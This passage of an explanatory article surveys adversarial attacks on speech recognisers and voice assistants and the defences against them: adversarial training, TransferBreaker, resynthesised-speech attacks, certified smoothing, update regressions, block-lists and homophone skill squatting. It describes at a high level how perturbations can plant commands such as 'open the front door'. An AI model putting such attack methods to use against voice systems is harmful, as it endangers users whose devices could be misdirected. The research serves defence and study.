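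How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to a flagged command. A company can't have staff investigate 1,000 harmless commands to find one attack. But if the assistant only asks the user to confirm on a phone, someone who gives 20 commands a day would see a false alarm about once every 50 days at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 20%, they would see four a day, and most people would soon turn the feature off.

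## Can a recogniser be trained or proved robust?

Detection and cleaning leave the recogniser unchanged. A company can also retrain it so that small changes to the sound have less effect on the text, or try to prove that changes below a certain size have no effect. Neither approach requires deciding whether a recording is an attack, so the false alarms that trouble detectors are less of a problem. However, both usually reduce accuracy on ordinary speech.

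### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct transcripts. The aim is to find parameters θ that keep the correct text y probable for each recording x, even under the worst perturbation d within a limit ε:

minimise over θ the average of [max over |d| ≤ ε of −log p(y | x + d)]

The software handles the inner part of this formula first. For each batch of recordings, it runs an untargeted attack on the current model to find damaging perturbations, then adjusts the parameters to make the correct texts more probable for the altered recordings. It runs a new attack for the next batch because the model has changed and the old perturbations no longer fit it.

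Nafez and colleagues derive roughly what this training rewards. If ε is small, then:

worst loss ≈ ordinary loss + ε × sum of the absolute slopes

The gradient consists of one slope for each number in the recording. If a two-second clip has 32,000 slopes with an average size of 0.02 and ε is 0.001, the attack adds 0.64 to the loss, which cuts the probability of the correct text almost in half. Adversarial training therefore has to reduce all 32,000 slopes at once while keeping the model sensitive enough to tell "coal" from "call".

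Making a recogniser robust is difficult even for images. Nafez and colleagues report that the best ordinary models reach about 88% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The best robust models correctly classify 77% of unaltered photographs and 58% of attacked ones.

Speech is harder than image classification. An ImageNet classifier chooses once from 1,000 labels, whereas Whisper chooses from a much larger vocabulary for every token, so an attacker can damage the transcript at many points, and one wrong token can lead to more. One attack made Whisper replace a Portuguese sentence about a late train with the Portuguese for "Subtitles by the Amara.org community. Thank you for watching." Recognisers with a CTC output tend to fail more locally, breaking words into misspelt fragments.

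The repeated attacks also slow training. With about 30 hours of Polish speech and one graphics card, a pass through the data took 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning of Whisper-medium and 2.91 hours for adversarial training.

### Protecting a fine-tuned copy of a public model

The attack by Nafez and colleagues showed that a company gets little protection from fine-tuning a public recogniser and keeping the result secret. Even fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish speech instead of 30 reduced the error rate under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

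Their defence, TransferBreaker, is a modified form of adversarial training. The table gives average word error rates for four recognisers: two versions of Whisper, a wav2vec 2.0 model, and MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages. Each was fine-tuned separately for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker had access only to the public models, and the signal-to-noise ratio was at least 27 dB.

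| Training | WER, ordinary speech | WER, attacked speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Standard adversarial training is meant to make a model resist every perturbation within the limit. An attacker who has only the public model can't find the worst perturbation for the private one, so much of that training is wasted. TransferBreaker focuses on perturbations such an attacker could produce.

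Base adversarial fine-tuning computes the training perturbations on the public model. The public model never changes, so the private model can learn to resist a stable set of perturbations.

HybridGrad is designed for an attacker who knows about the defence and can apply the same training to another copy of the public model, then attack that copy. It therefore computes some perturbations from the gradients of both the public model and the private model being trained. It gives nearly all the weight to the public model at first and equal weight to both by the last step.

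Latent Jacobian regularisation compares the numbers inside the two models. It penalises the private model if its internal representation of an altered recording differs from the public model's representation of the original:

penalty = average of (private model's value for x + d − public model's value for x)²

The total loss is the loss on ordinary speech, plus 4 times the loss on altered speech, plus 2.5 times this penalty. Results for Whisper-medium in Polish show how the components interact:

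| Components | Ordinary speech | Attack made on the public model | Attack made on a defended copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base adversarial fine-tuning | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| The same, with the penalty | 10.8% | 19.5% | 56.6% |
| The same, with HybridGrad but no penalty | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
| All three | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

HybridGrad strengthens the defence against the informed attacker but weakens it against the simpler attack. The penalty recovers some of that loss, but a company that expected only simple attacks would still do better without HybridGrad.

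The full method's error rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows. These figures are again for Whisper-medium in Polish:

| What the attacker has | WER |
|---|---|
| The public model | 24.2% |
| The public model, the defence method and other recordings | 44.1% |
| The public model, the defence method and the company's training data | 48.6% |
| The private model itself | 57.5% |

In six Polish and Portuguese tests, attacks made on a defended copy gave TransferBreaker error rates of 37.2% to 48.9%. Its average was 43.1%, compared with 45.0% for standard adversarial training. In the same tests, its lead against the simpler attack was about 14 points. Most of its advantage therefore disappears once the attacker knows about the defence. The remaining two points could be chance, because the researchers did not repeat the training runs.

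TransferBreaker was tested only against untargeted attacks and comes with no guarantee. A model that kept the correct transcript under every perturbation would also stop an attacker from planting "open the front door", but a model with an error rate of 27.8% is far from that. It is unclear how much harder TransferBreaker makes a targeted attack.

### Is the lost accuracy worth it?

TransferBreaker adds 2.5 percentage points to the error rate on ordinary speech, or 25 more errors in every 1,000 words. In return, it removes 64.8 points under the simpler attack. If p is the share of recordings that an attacker has altered, the average error rate falls only if:

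64.8 × p > 2.5 × (1 − p)

This requires p to be above 3.7%, or about one recording in 27. Attacks on an ordinary voice assistant are presumably much rarer than that, so most customers would get a slightly less accurate product. The defence makes more sense where a few altered recordings could do a lot of damage, for example if someone wants to hide a conversation from a bank's compliance monitoring.

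The calculation may overstate the loss of accuracy, because customers often speak in worse conditions than the test used. Nafez and colleagues also tried the Polish models on speech compressed as for a mobile phone call. On this speech, TransferBreaker was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning for all three recognisers they tested, with an error rate of 15.6% instead of 17.8% for Whisper-medium. With background chatter, it was more accurate for two of the three. The defended models were also more accurate than the unmodified public ones, whose error rates on ordinary speech average 24.5% across the twelve main tests.

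TransferBreaker also lengthens training, to 5.2 hours per pass for Whisper-medium, about twelve times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. The company does this training only once, and the finished model runs at normal speed.

### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

In adversarial training, a change counts as small if the signal the attacker adds stays within a set limit. This is a poor measure of whether two recordings sound alike. Delaying a recording by a thousandth of a second makes no audible difference, but it changes almost every sample, and the difference can be far above the limit. An attacker can therefore look for changes that people barely notice but that the training never covered.

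The attack by Liao and colleagues does this by resynthesising the speech. One neural network, WavLM, turns the recording into features that describe how it sounds, such as which speech sounds occur and when. The attacker alters these features by up to a tenth of their overall size. A vocoder, a network that turns features into sound, then generates a new recording:

altered recording = vocoder(features of x + change)

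The attacker uses gradients to find a change to the recording that makes Whisper-small assign a low probability to the correct transcript, while penalising jittery or unusually high-pitched sound. This takes 50 steps and about ten seconds per recording.

The researchers tested the results on four versions of Whisper-small with different forms of adversarial training. For comparison, they developed several older attacks against the undefended model and tested those on the same four versions. The table gives word error rates for English audiobooks.

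| Attack | Undefended Whisper-small | Four adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.70–5.86% |
| PGD, a basic gradient attack | 61.06% | 8.13–9.80% |
| VMI-FGSM, designed to transfer better | 78.84% | 30.29–39.14% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.52% | 5.94–6.11% |
| Resynthesised speech | 75.43% | 67.23–71.26% |

Adversarial training stopped almost all of the basic attack and Muting Whisper but had little effect on the attack that used resynthesised speech. The results for Mandarin were similar. When the researchers resynthesised speech without trying to mislead Whisper, the error rate was only 6.6%, so resynthesis alone doesn't explain the errors.

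People could still understand the altered speech. Ten volunteers transcribed it with an error rate of 5.47%, and they heard no difference between the altered and original recordings in 86% of pairs. The group was small, and Liao and colleagues call for larger listening tests.

The low figures in the table probably overstate the benefit of adversarial training. The attacker made every perturbation on the undefended model and never adapted it to the defended ones. When Nafez and colleagues attacked adversarially trained models directly, the error rates were 54% to 62%. They tested different models and languages, but the gap suggests that many of the older attacks failed because they did not transfer to the defended models.

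Training on resynthesised speech might well reduce the attack's effect, just as training on noise reduced the effect of noise. None of the four defended versions had such training, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack is impossible to resist, only that resistance to added noise is weak evidence of resistance to other changes. TransferBreaker was also tested only against added noise, so its 27.8% is weak evidence of how well it would resist a resynthesised voice.

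### Proving that a small change has no effect

A failed attack never proves a model is safe, since a better attack may exist. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a method that does produce a proof, for software that sorts inputs into classes. The software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

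The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. Suppose the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. No perturbation smaller than the certified radius R can then change the answer:

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. If a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has probability p of falling below z, then Φ⁻¹(p) is z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 because half of the numbers fall below the mean, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

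Suppose a door lock has to decide whether a one-second clip is "yes" or "no". On a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, it adds noise with σ = 0.01, and 90% of the noisy copies come out as "yes". Then:

R = 0.005 × [1.28 − (−1.28)] = 0.0128

The proof works because a small perturbation moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly compared with its width. In the worst case, the boundary between "yes" and "no" lies directly across the path of the movement. The share of "yes" answers is then:

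Φ(1.28 − |d| / σ)

Here Φ turns z back into a probability, and |d| is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all samples. If |d| is 0.005, at least 78% of the copies come out as "yes". At 0.0128 the guaranteed share drops to 50%, and the proof does not cover larger changes. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger limit on |d| from these probabilities alone.

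The radius in this example is tiny. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, so a perturbation spread evenly across them can change each one by only 0.0128 / √16,000, or about 0.0001. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05, the SNR is about 54 dB. The perturbations in the TransferBreaker tests, at 27 dB, had about 22 times the amplitude.

More noise gives a larger radius if the copies still agree, but it also makes the input harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of photographs correctly, and Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49%. A model with σ = 1 classified 44% correctly, and they could certify a correct answer within a radius of 3 for only 12%. A perturbation of size 1 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each, out of 255.

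### Voting on transcripts

This method needs one answer to win most of the votes, which rarely happens with whole transcripts. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and a recogniser gets each word right in 95% of the noisy copies. If the errors are independent, only about 36% of the copies (0.95²⁰) give the correct sentence. Olivier and Raj (2021) report in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that even with their most stable models, 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts, so the vote was tied.

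They voted on individual words instead, using an older tool called ROVER that aligns the transcripts and takes the most common word at each position. Suppose the transcripts of three noisy copies are "open a front door", "open the font door" and "often the front door". The vote gives the correct sentence, "open the front door", even though each transcript has an error.

They also trained the recogniser on noisy speech, which mattered more than voting. With σ = 0.02, DeepSpeech2, an older CTC recogniser, had a word error rate of 63% on audiobooks. Voting over 16 copies reduced this to 50%, and adding the training brought it down to 12%, compared with 9.7% for the original recogniser without noise. (One passage of the paper gives the noise levels as 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0.01 and 0.02, but the smaller values fit the reported SNRs better.)

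The researchers then used 100 recordings to attack the system with full knowledge of the defence. The last column gives the SNR at which a targeted attack succeeded.

| DeepSpeech2 | WER, no attack | WER, untargeted attack at 30 dB | WER, untargeted attack at 20 dB | SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 89% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Noise training and voting, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 43% | 81% | 14 dB |
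| Noise training and voting, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 46% | 77% | 8 dB |

The targeted attack still worked, but at the higher noise level it needed a perturbation with about nine times the amplitude, which was clearly audible. The defence did less well against untargeted attacks. Nearly half of the words were wrong at 30 dB, where Olivier and Raj estimate that people would find the noise hard to hear, yet they describe the defence as successful against all attacks with inaudible distortion.

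These are measurements, not proofs. To get a certificate, Olivier and Raj turn the transcript into a yes-or-no question: is the word error rate, compared with a reference transcript, below some limit k? If a share p of the noisy copies passes, with p above one half, then more than half will still pass after any perturbation smaller than:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The paper reports no certified radius for any recording, because computing one would mean running the recogniser on tens of thousands of noisy copies of each sentence, which was too slow. At a tenth of a second per copy, 10,000 copies would take nearly 17 minutes.

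The certificate would also weight every word equally. With "ask Lyft for a ride" as the reference and k at 25%, the transcript "ask lift for a ride" passes because only one word in five is wrong. An attacker could change the one word that determines where the request goes, and the guarantee would still hold.

### Later certificates

Another approach checks the network's output directly instead of sampling noisy copies of the input. *STR-Cert* (2024) does this for software that reads text in photographs using a CTC decoder, a type also used in many speech recognisers. For each slice of the input, the method lists every letter that could score highest after a permitted change. It then checks whether all combinations of these letters decode to the same text.

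Checking each slice separately would not be enough, because two changes that are harmless alone can alter the text together. For example, the sequence "r r _ i i d _ e e" gives "ride". Changing only one "r" to a blank still gives "ride", but changing both gives "ide". This method would be demanding for speech, because 30 seconds of sound has 1,500 slices at one per 20 milliseconds.

A certificate can also cover a simpler decision than the transcript. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) certifies the decision about which language a person is speaking, but mainly against changes to the features inside the model. The certified radius for sound is the radius for those features divided by the most that the earlier layers could magnify a change. For a deep network, the provable maximum can be far above the actual magnification. If the radius for the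 features is 1 and the maximum is 100,000, the certificate covers only changes to the sound smaller than 0.00001. The paper therefore treats its certificates for sound as conservative diagnostics.

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) studies a model like Moshi, which listens and speaks at the same time. A neural codec turns the user's speech into codes, and the model replies without first transcribing the request. The defence adds noise to the numbers inside the codec during training and penalises the model if its reply changes. The attacker knew the model and the defence, kept the perturbation below the threshold of hearing, and tried to force a chosen reply.

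| Defence | Forced replies | WER without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 7.4% |
| Training on random noise | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| Smoothing the input | 28.9% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial training | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| New method | 8.3% | 7.7% |

The new method looks best on both counts, but the 8.3% may be too low because the attack relies on a gradient shortcut similar to the one that Prescott and colleagues found too weak against codecs that clean audio.

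The certificate applies to a slower version of the system that combines 1,000 noisy copies. It covers the general category of the reply, as judged by separate software, not the exact words. For 47.0% of the decisions, it guarantees that the category stays the same within a radius of 0.5, measured inside the codec. The largest radius it could certify is 0.616, because even if all 1,000 copies agree, the probability that a noisy copy produces the most common category (p_A) can only be bounded below by 0.9931 at 99.9% confidence. With a noise level of σ = 0.25, that bound gives a radius of about 0.25 × 2.46.

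Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate that this radius corresponds to a perturbation 26 dB below the threshold of hearing, or about a twentieth of the amplitude a person could just detect. The attacks they tested ranged from 20 dB below the threshold up to the threshold itself, so the proof covers none of them. They describe the proof as a guaranteed floor.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certified radius for added noise gives no guarantee against most other ways of altering speech. A resynthesised voice is usually far outside the radius, even if it sounds the same to a listener. A command sent by ultrasound is too, because the microphone adds a whole spoken sentence to the recording.

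A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong. In the 2018 tests, Alexa opened the skill "Call" every time people asked for "Coal". If 99% of the noisy copies of "coal" came out as "call", the theorem would certify "call", and the mistake would become harder to change. Skill squatting exploits such mistakes without altering the audio, so no certified radius, however large, prevents it. Adversarial training uses the correct transcripts, so it could reduce some of these errors, but it can't separate homophones such as "Capital One" and "Capital Won".

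## Can these errors be patched like software bugs?

Some weaknesses in voice assistants are ordinary software bugs. When Esposito and colleagues played "Echo, turn off" over Bluetooth, for example, the Echo stopped lowering its volume after each wake word. Presumably some condition in the device's code was wrong. Once an engineer fixes it, the fix applies to every later command, in any voice. A better microphone filter can provide a similarly general fix for commands sent by ultrasound.

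A recogniser's parameters jointly produce every transcript, so there is no faulty line of code that turns "coal" into "call". To correct that one word, an engineer has to retrain the model, which also changes the probabilities for other recordings.

### Moving a boundary

Suppose a simple recogniser measures one property of a vowel on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs "coal" above 0.5 and "call" below. The measurements for the two vowels overlap because people pronounce them differently. In a test with 100 recordings of each word, 10 of "coal" fall below 0.5 and 5 of "call" fall above it, giving 15 errors.

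An engineer then lowers the boundary to 0.4. The recogniser now gets only 3 recordings of "coal" wrong, but 9 of "call". Total errors have fallen to 12, yet it now gets 4 recordings of "call" wrong that it used to get right. A real recogniser has boundaries between a vast number of possible transcripts, and retraining can move any of them.

Researchers call these new mistakes negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure them as a share of all inputs:

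negative flip rate = inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all inputs

In the example, this is 4/200, or 2%.

Yan and colleagues at Amazon compared two copies of the same image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If half of those differences are new mistakes, replacing one copy with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no gain in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still gave a rate of about 3%.

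Language software has the same problem. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in text classifiers after even the slightest changes to training. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for some language model updates, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Summarisation had many flips partly because summaries are scored on a continuous scale, so even a small change in a summary can lower its score.

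Another useful measure is the share of a new model's errors that the update caused. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calculates this by dividing the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. Suppose an updated assistant misinterprets 5% of requests, down from 6%, and its negative flip rate is 2%. Then 40% of its errors are ones the old version didn't make. Many customers would find that something that used to work had broken, even though the overall error rate fell.

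### Can an update keep the old correct answers?

Engineers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one where the old one was right. The method by Yan and colleagues adds a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + weight × (new model's outputs − old model's outputs)²

One training method gives more weight to inputs the old model got right. For one image classifier, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, with almost no change in the overall error rate. Averaging the outputs of several networks cut the rate to 1.70%, but took about 16 times as many parameters. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead blends the old and new models' parameters, and reports up to three times fewer negative flips. None of these methods guarantees that the new model will keep every correct answer of the old one.

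Preserving ordinary correct answers can also make a model easier to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven image classifiers trained to resist attacks. Even when the new model was more robust on average than the old one, the attack program succeeded against the new model but failed against the old one on roughly 2% to 6% of the test pictures.

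The table shows one such update. The last row is for the researchers' own method, which trains the new model on attacked pictures and penalises it for losing the old model's resistance.

| Model | Wrong on ordinary pictures | Newly wrong | Wrong under attack | Newly vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15.48% | – | 44.05% | – |
| New model | 12.89% | 3.27% | 40.65% | 5.25% |
| New model, retrained with Yan and colleagues' method | 5.35% | 1.12% | 84.05% | 40.35% |
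| New model, retrained with Angioni and colleagues' method | 11.81% | 2.27% | 40.45% | 4.85% |

Retraining with the method by Yan and colleagues gave excellent results on ordinary pictures but destroyed most of the model's resistance to attack. The other method avoided this but still left 4.85% of the pictures newly vulnerable. Across ten updates, it reduced that share by an average of only 0.18 percentage points compared with replacing the old model. An attacker who fails against one version of a model therefore has some reason to try again after the next update.

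### When a speech fix breaks something else

No published study appears to count negative flips between two versions of a speech recogniser, but engineers have described similar problems. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make one fairly small model pass nine tests. One test required a word error rate of at most 25.25% for Greek in noisy places, which took about 1,500 training steps on noisy Greek to achieve. But after about 250 steps, the model no longer identified English speech as English often enough to pass another test. With a different mix of training data, it kept passing that test until about 1,250 steps, but the Greek error rate stalled near 26%.

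The researchers ran each experiment once, so the exact numbers are uncertain. They also found that adding 835 hours of studio-quality English did nothing to protect accuracy on noisy English, while adding 577 hours of noisy meetings did. Engineers seem to need recordings that sound like the audio on which they want to preserve accuracy. The team eventually replaced the single model with several and used software to choose between them.

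Correcting a speech recogniser's errors on a few names can badly damage its other abilities. *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Whisper to translate rare words, such as "Carcassonne", made its Chinese transcription collapse. The paper's remedy is to calculate how fine-tuning changed each parameter, then merge those changes into the original model more carefully. How much this reduced the damage depended on the merging method. A company that teaches its recogniser a new brand name faces the same kind of risk.

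Engineers can limit the damage if they know what they want to preserve. *Unified Gradient Projection* (2026) studied Whisper models trained on one language after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, a measure of lost accuracy on the earlier languages reached 89.80% for Whisper-medium. A method that used a few recordings from each earlier language at every step kept the measure at 0.04% for the larger Whisper-large-v3. That figure is an average, so recognition of some words could still have worsened.

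Correcting transcripts with a language model also introduces new errors while fixing old ones. When Hao and colleagues used GPT-5.1 on their unpublished Frisian recordings, it improved 54.9% of the sentences and made 7.5% worse. On the public recordings, they also had it choose from the recogniser's five candidates without writing anything new, which improved 13.6% of the sentences and made 2.7% worse.

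Some apparent new errors are harmless. In one test by Petrocheilos and colleagues, the error rate rose from 4.46% to 8.42% with a new version because of a single phone number. The new version wrote the number in digits, as intended, but the reference transcript had it in words.

### What a block-list fixes

Engineers can also correct a model's output without changing the model. Petrocheilos and colleagues did this after one of their models, based on Whisper, started adding fluent stock phrases unrelated to the audio.

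The team first looked for the cause, as a programmer would. A controlled experiment pointed to one package of training data, but removing it didn't produce a model that passed the other tests. A later change made the stock phrases more common. The team then concluded that the real cause was an interaction between how they had standardised one set of Greek transcripts and how often they had repeated those transcripts in training. They stopped another retraining attempt partway through.

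Finally, they wrote a filter that deleted seven listed phrases from the output. The first version made the results worse because the list included "ok" and "okay", which Greek speakers do say in meetings. None of the 26 unwanted phrases in the test contained either word. Without those two words, the filter cut the number of unwanted phrases from 26 to 0 and left the other measures unchanged to two decimal places.

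This is a good result, and the filter took far less work than retraining, but it removes only the phrases on its list. Other made-up phrases still get through, and the filter can delete a listed phrase that someone really said.

A block-list is even less useful against skill squatting. The software can't determine from the text alone which word a person said, so a rule that changes "call" to "coal" would help people who want the skill "Coal" but misdirect everyone who wants "Call".

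A company also can't list every dangerous recording. One second of sound has 16,000 samples, and each can typically take 65,536 values, so there are about 10^77,000 possible one-second recordings. If a filter blocks one exact file, the attacker can evade it by changing a single sample.

### Some names sound exactly the same

Retraining can't separate two names if the sound contains nothing to separate them. Suppose an assistant has skills called Lyft and Lift, and people ask for each equally often. Any recogniser that uses only the sound will then be wrong half the time. In general, the lowest possible error rate is:

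minimum error rate = average over recordings of [1 − highest p(y | x)]

If two names sound the same and are equally likely, the recogniser's lowest possible error rate is 50%. If people ask for Lyft fifty times as often as Lift, that minimum falls to 1/51, or about 2%. But the recogniser reaches it by always choosing Lyft, so everyone who wants Lift gets the wrong skill.

More training data can't lower this minimum, because it comes from the language and not from the model. Of the 24 systematic errors that Kumar and colleagues found, 8 were homophones. Accents add more errors, because some Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" the same way and others don't. The same pair of names can therefore be impossible to tell apart when one customer says them and easy when another does.

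An attacker can register a name that sounds identical to an existing one, such as "Capital Won" for "Capital One". However, registering the name doesn't make people equally likely to want either one. If nobody wants Capital Won, an assistant that always opens Capital One will make almost no mistakes. The attack works if the assistant has a poor estimate of what people want, as Alexa apparently did when it opened "Sale" for people who asked for "Sail".

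A more patient attacker could give the new skill real users. If thousands of people enjoy a free quiz called "Lift", an assistant can't send all their requests to Lyft. Any system that uses only the sound will then make some errors. A system that also uses a record of the customer's skills can make fewer, and one that shows both names on a screen can avoid guessing. Homophones therefore limit what a recogniser can do, but the assistant as a whole may still open the right skill.

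### How much can testing show?

For errors that better training could remove, a company still has to find out whether any remain. Suppose each command fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n random commands all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Even if a million randomly chosen test commands all succeed, the failure rate could still be 3 in a million. A service that handles 100 million commands a day could then have 300 failures a day. To show that the service has at most one failure a day, the company running it would need about 300 million test commands without a failure. At five seconds each, that is about 48 years of audio, and somebody would have to know the correct interpretation of every command. Because of negative flips, the company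 would also have to repeat the test after each update.

The same model doesn't always transcribe a recording the same way. When Petrocheilos and colleagues transcribed 719 recordings a second time, seven transcripts changed. Kumar and colleagues also saw Alexa's transcripts vary, and suggest Amazon may have been comparing different versions or updating its models during the test. An outside tester may not know which model passed the test.

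Attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose inputs at random. Prescott and colleagues found that random noise barely affected Whisper, while an attack with the same size limit caused many errors. Suppose only one perturbation in a trillion turns "no" into "yes". A million random trials would have about a one in a million chance of finding one, but an attacker can follow the gradient towards it.

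Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that calculating the exact distance to the nearest error, instead of sampling, is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Testers therefore rely on attack programs, which can miss errors. Of the hundreds of defences published since 2014, Ford and colleagues knew of only one whose robustness a third party had confirmed.

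Testing can't prove that ordinary software is free of bugs either. But programmers can read the code and sometimes prove that it works for every possible input, whereas proofs for recognisers cover only very small changes to the sound. The calculation above shows how little a successful test can rule out, not that any errors remain.

### Why rare errors can still be close

Geometry gives a more direct reason to expect nearby errors. Take one recording and make many noisy copies by adding a random number from a bell curve, with standard deviation s, to each sample. Let m be the share of copies that the recogniser gets wrong. As long as m is below one half, Ford and colleagues show that for any model:

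median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ s × Φ⁻¹(1 − m)

Distance and the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ have the same meanings here as for certified radii.

The simplest case is a flat boundary with every error on the far side. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and it is a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. If 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary, the boundary must be 2.33s from the original recording. Half of the copies move towards the boundary and half away from it, so the median copy is also 2.33s away. A theorem from 1975 shows that no other shape with the same error rate puts the errors farther from the median copy.

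This distance is tiny compared with the noise. Each of the 16,000 samples in a second of sound changes by about s, so the length of the noise is about s × √16,000, or 126s.

| Share of noisy copies that are wrong (m) | Median distance to an error, at most | How many times longer the noise is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3s | 54 |
| 0.1% | 3.1s | 41 |
| One in a million | 4.8s | 27 |
| One in a billion | 6.0s | 21 |

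Making errors 10,000 times rarer, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. If the noise is 20 dB below the speech and the recogniser gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, a perturbation about 55 dB below the speech is enough to cause an error in at least half of the copies. The noise already in the recording is about 35 dB louder than the perturbation, so it would probably hide it.

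Ford and colleagues compared this limit with five image classifiers. Most of the distances they measured were already close to it, so the classifiers were about as robust as their error rates in noise allowed. For one photograph of a panda, they added noise with a typical length of 31.4, and 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, which accepted any wrong label, found an error at 0.024.

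To move errors further away, engineers have to reduce the error rate in noise, which is hard for new inputs. Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy pictures until it got 99.9% of them right, but it got 77.5% right on new pictures with the same noise.

### Does this prove that speech recognisers can be attacked?

The theorem holds for any model, so it applies to speech recognisers too. But Ford and colleagues tested only images, and nobody seems to have measured how close recognisers come to the limit. The theorem concerns noisy copies, so a clean recording made in a quiet room could be further from any error than its noisy copies are.

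The theorem also doesn't show that an attacker can plant a chosen command. In the formula, an error can be any wrong transcript, including one with a single misspelt word. For a targeted attack, m would be the share of noisy copies that are transcribed as, say, "open the front door". If that share is one in 10^30, the distance is at most 11.5s, which is still small compared with the noise. If it is one in 10^3,000, the limit is about 117s, almost the full length of the noise, so we learn very little from the theorem. Nobody can measure such small probabilities, so the evidence for targeted attacks comes from researchers who have made them.

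The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that the recogniser makes some errors in noise. It shows that any such errors must be close to most noisy copies. The assumption is easy to accept for open-ended speech, where even the best recognisers make errors without added noise, but it is less certain for a device that only has to tell "yes" from "no".

Other theorems try to cover ordinary inputs without added noise. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) studies points spread evenly over two spheres, one inside the other, where the model has to tell which sphere a point is on. If a model gets a share m of the points on a sphere of radius 1 wrong, the typical distance to an error is at most roughly:

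Φ⁻¹(1 − m) / √(number of dimensions)

With 16,000 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is about 0.018, or less than 2% of the radius. Shafahi and colleagues prove a related result in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018) for less regular data, as long as the probability isn't too concentrated in a small region.

Speech doesn't seem to meet either condition. Almost any list of 16,000 random numbers sounds like hiss, so real speech occupies a tiny part of the space of possible recordings. The tongue and lips also move slowly compared with the sampling rate, so neighbouring samples are closely related. If speech varied in only 100 independent ways, the distance in the sphere example would be about 0.23, which is a large change. Nobody knows how many independent ways speech varies in, and Ford and colleagues describe the distributions in this line of work as "toy" examples.

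That means these theorems don't prove the attack must be possible, but it doesn't make speech recognition safe, because an attacker can add sounds that no human voice would produce.

Adversarial training often makes a model more robust but less accurate, even though one might expect robustness and accuracy to improve together if errors cause the vulnerability. Ford and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the theorems, which limit how robust a model can be at a given error rate. A model well below that limit can become more robust without becoming more accurate.

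### People understand the altered recordings

One objection is that people resist these attacks. In tests by Liao and colleagues, volunteers understood nearly all of the resynthesised speech that misled Whisper-small. The words must still have been in the sound, so a better recogniser could in principle have transcribed them. These errors therefore differ from confusions between homophones, which nobody can tell apart by ear.

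But the comparison favours people, because the attacker searched for changes that mislead Whisper. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one recogniser often fails on another, so it is not surprising that one made for Whisper also fails on a person. A fair test would search for changes that mislead a particular listener, but nobody can compute gradients through a human brain to guide that search.

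The theorem also applies to people, at least if they give the same answer each time they hear the same recording. If a listener mishears 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within 2.3s of a sound that the listener would mishear. People may have nearby errors that nobody has a practical way to find.

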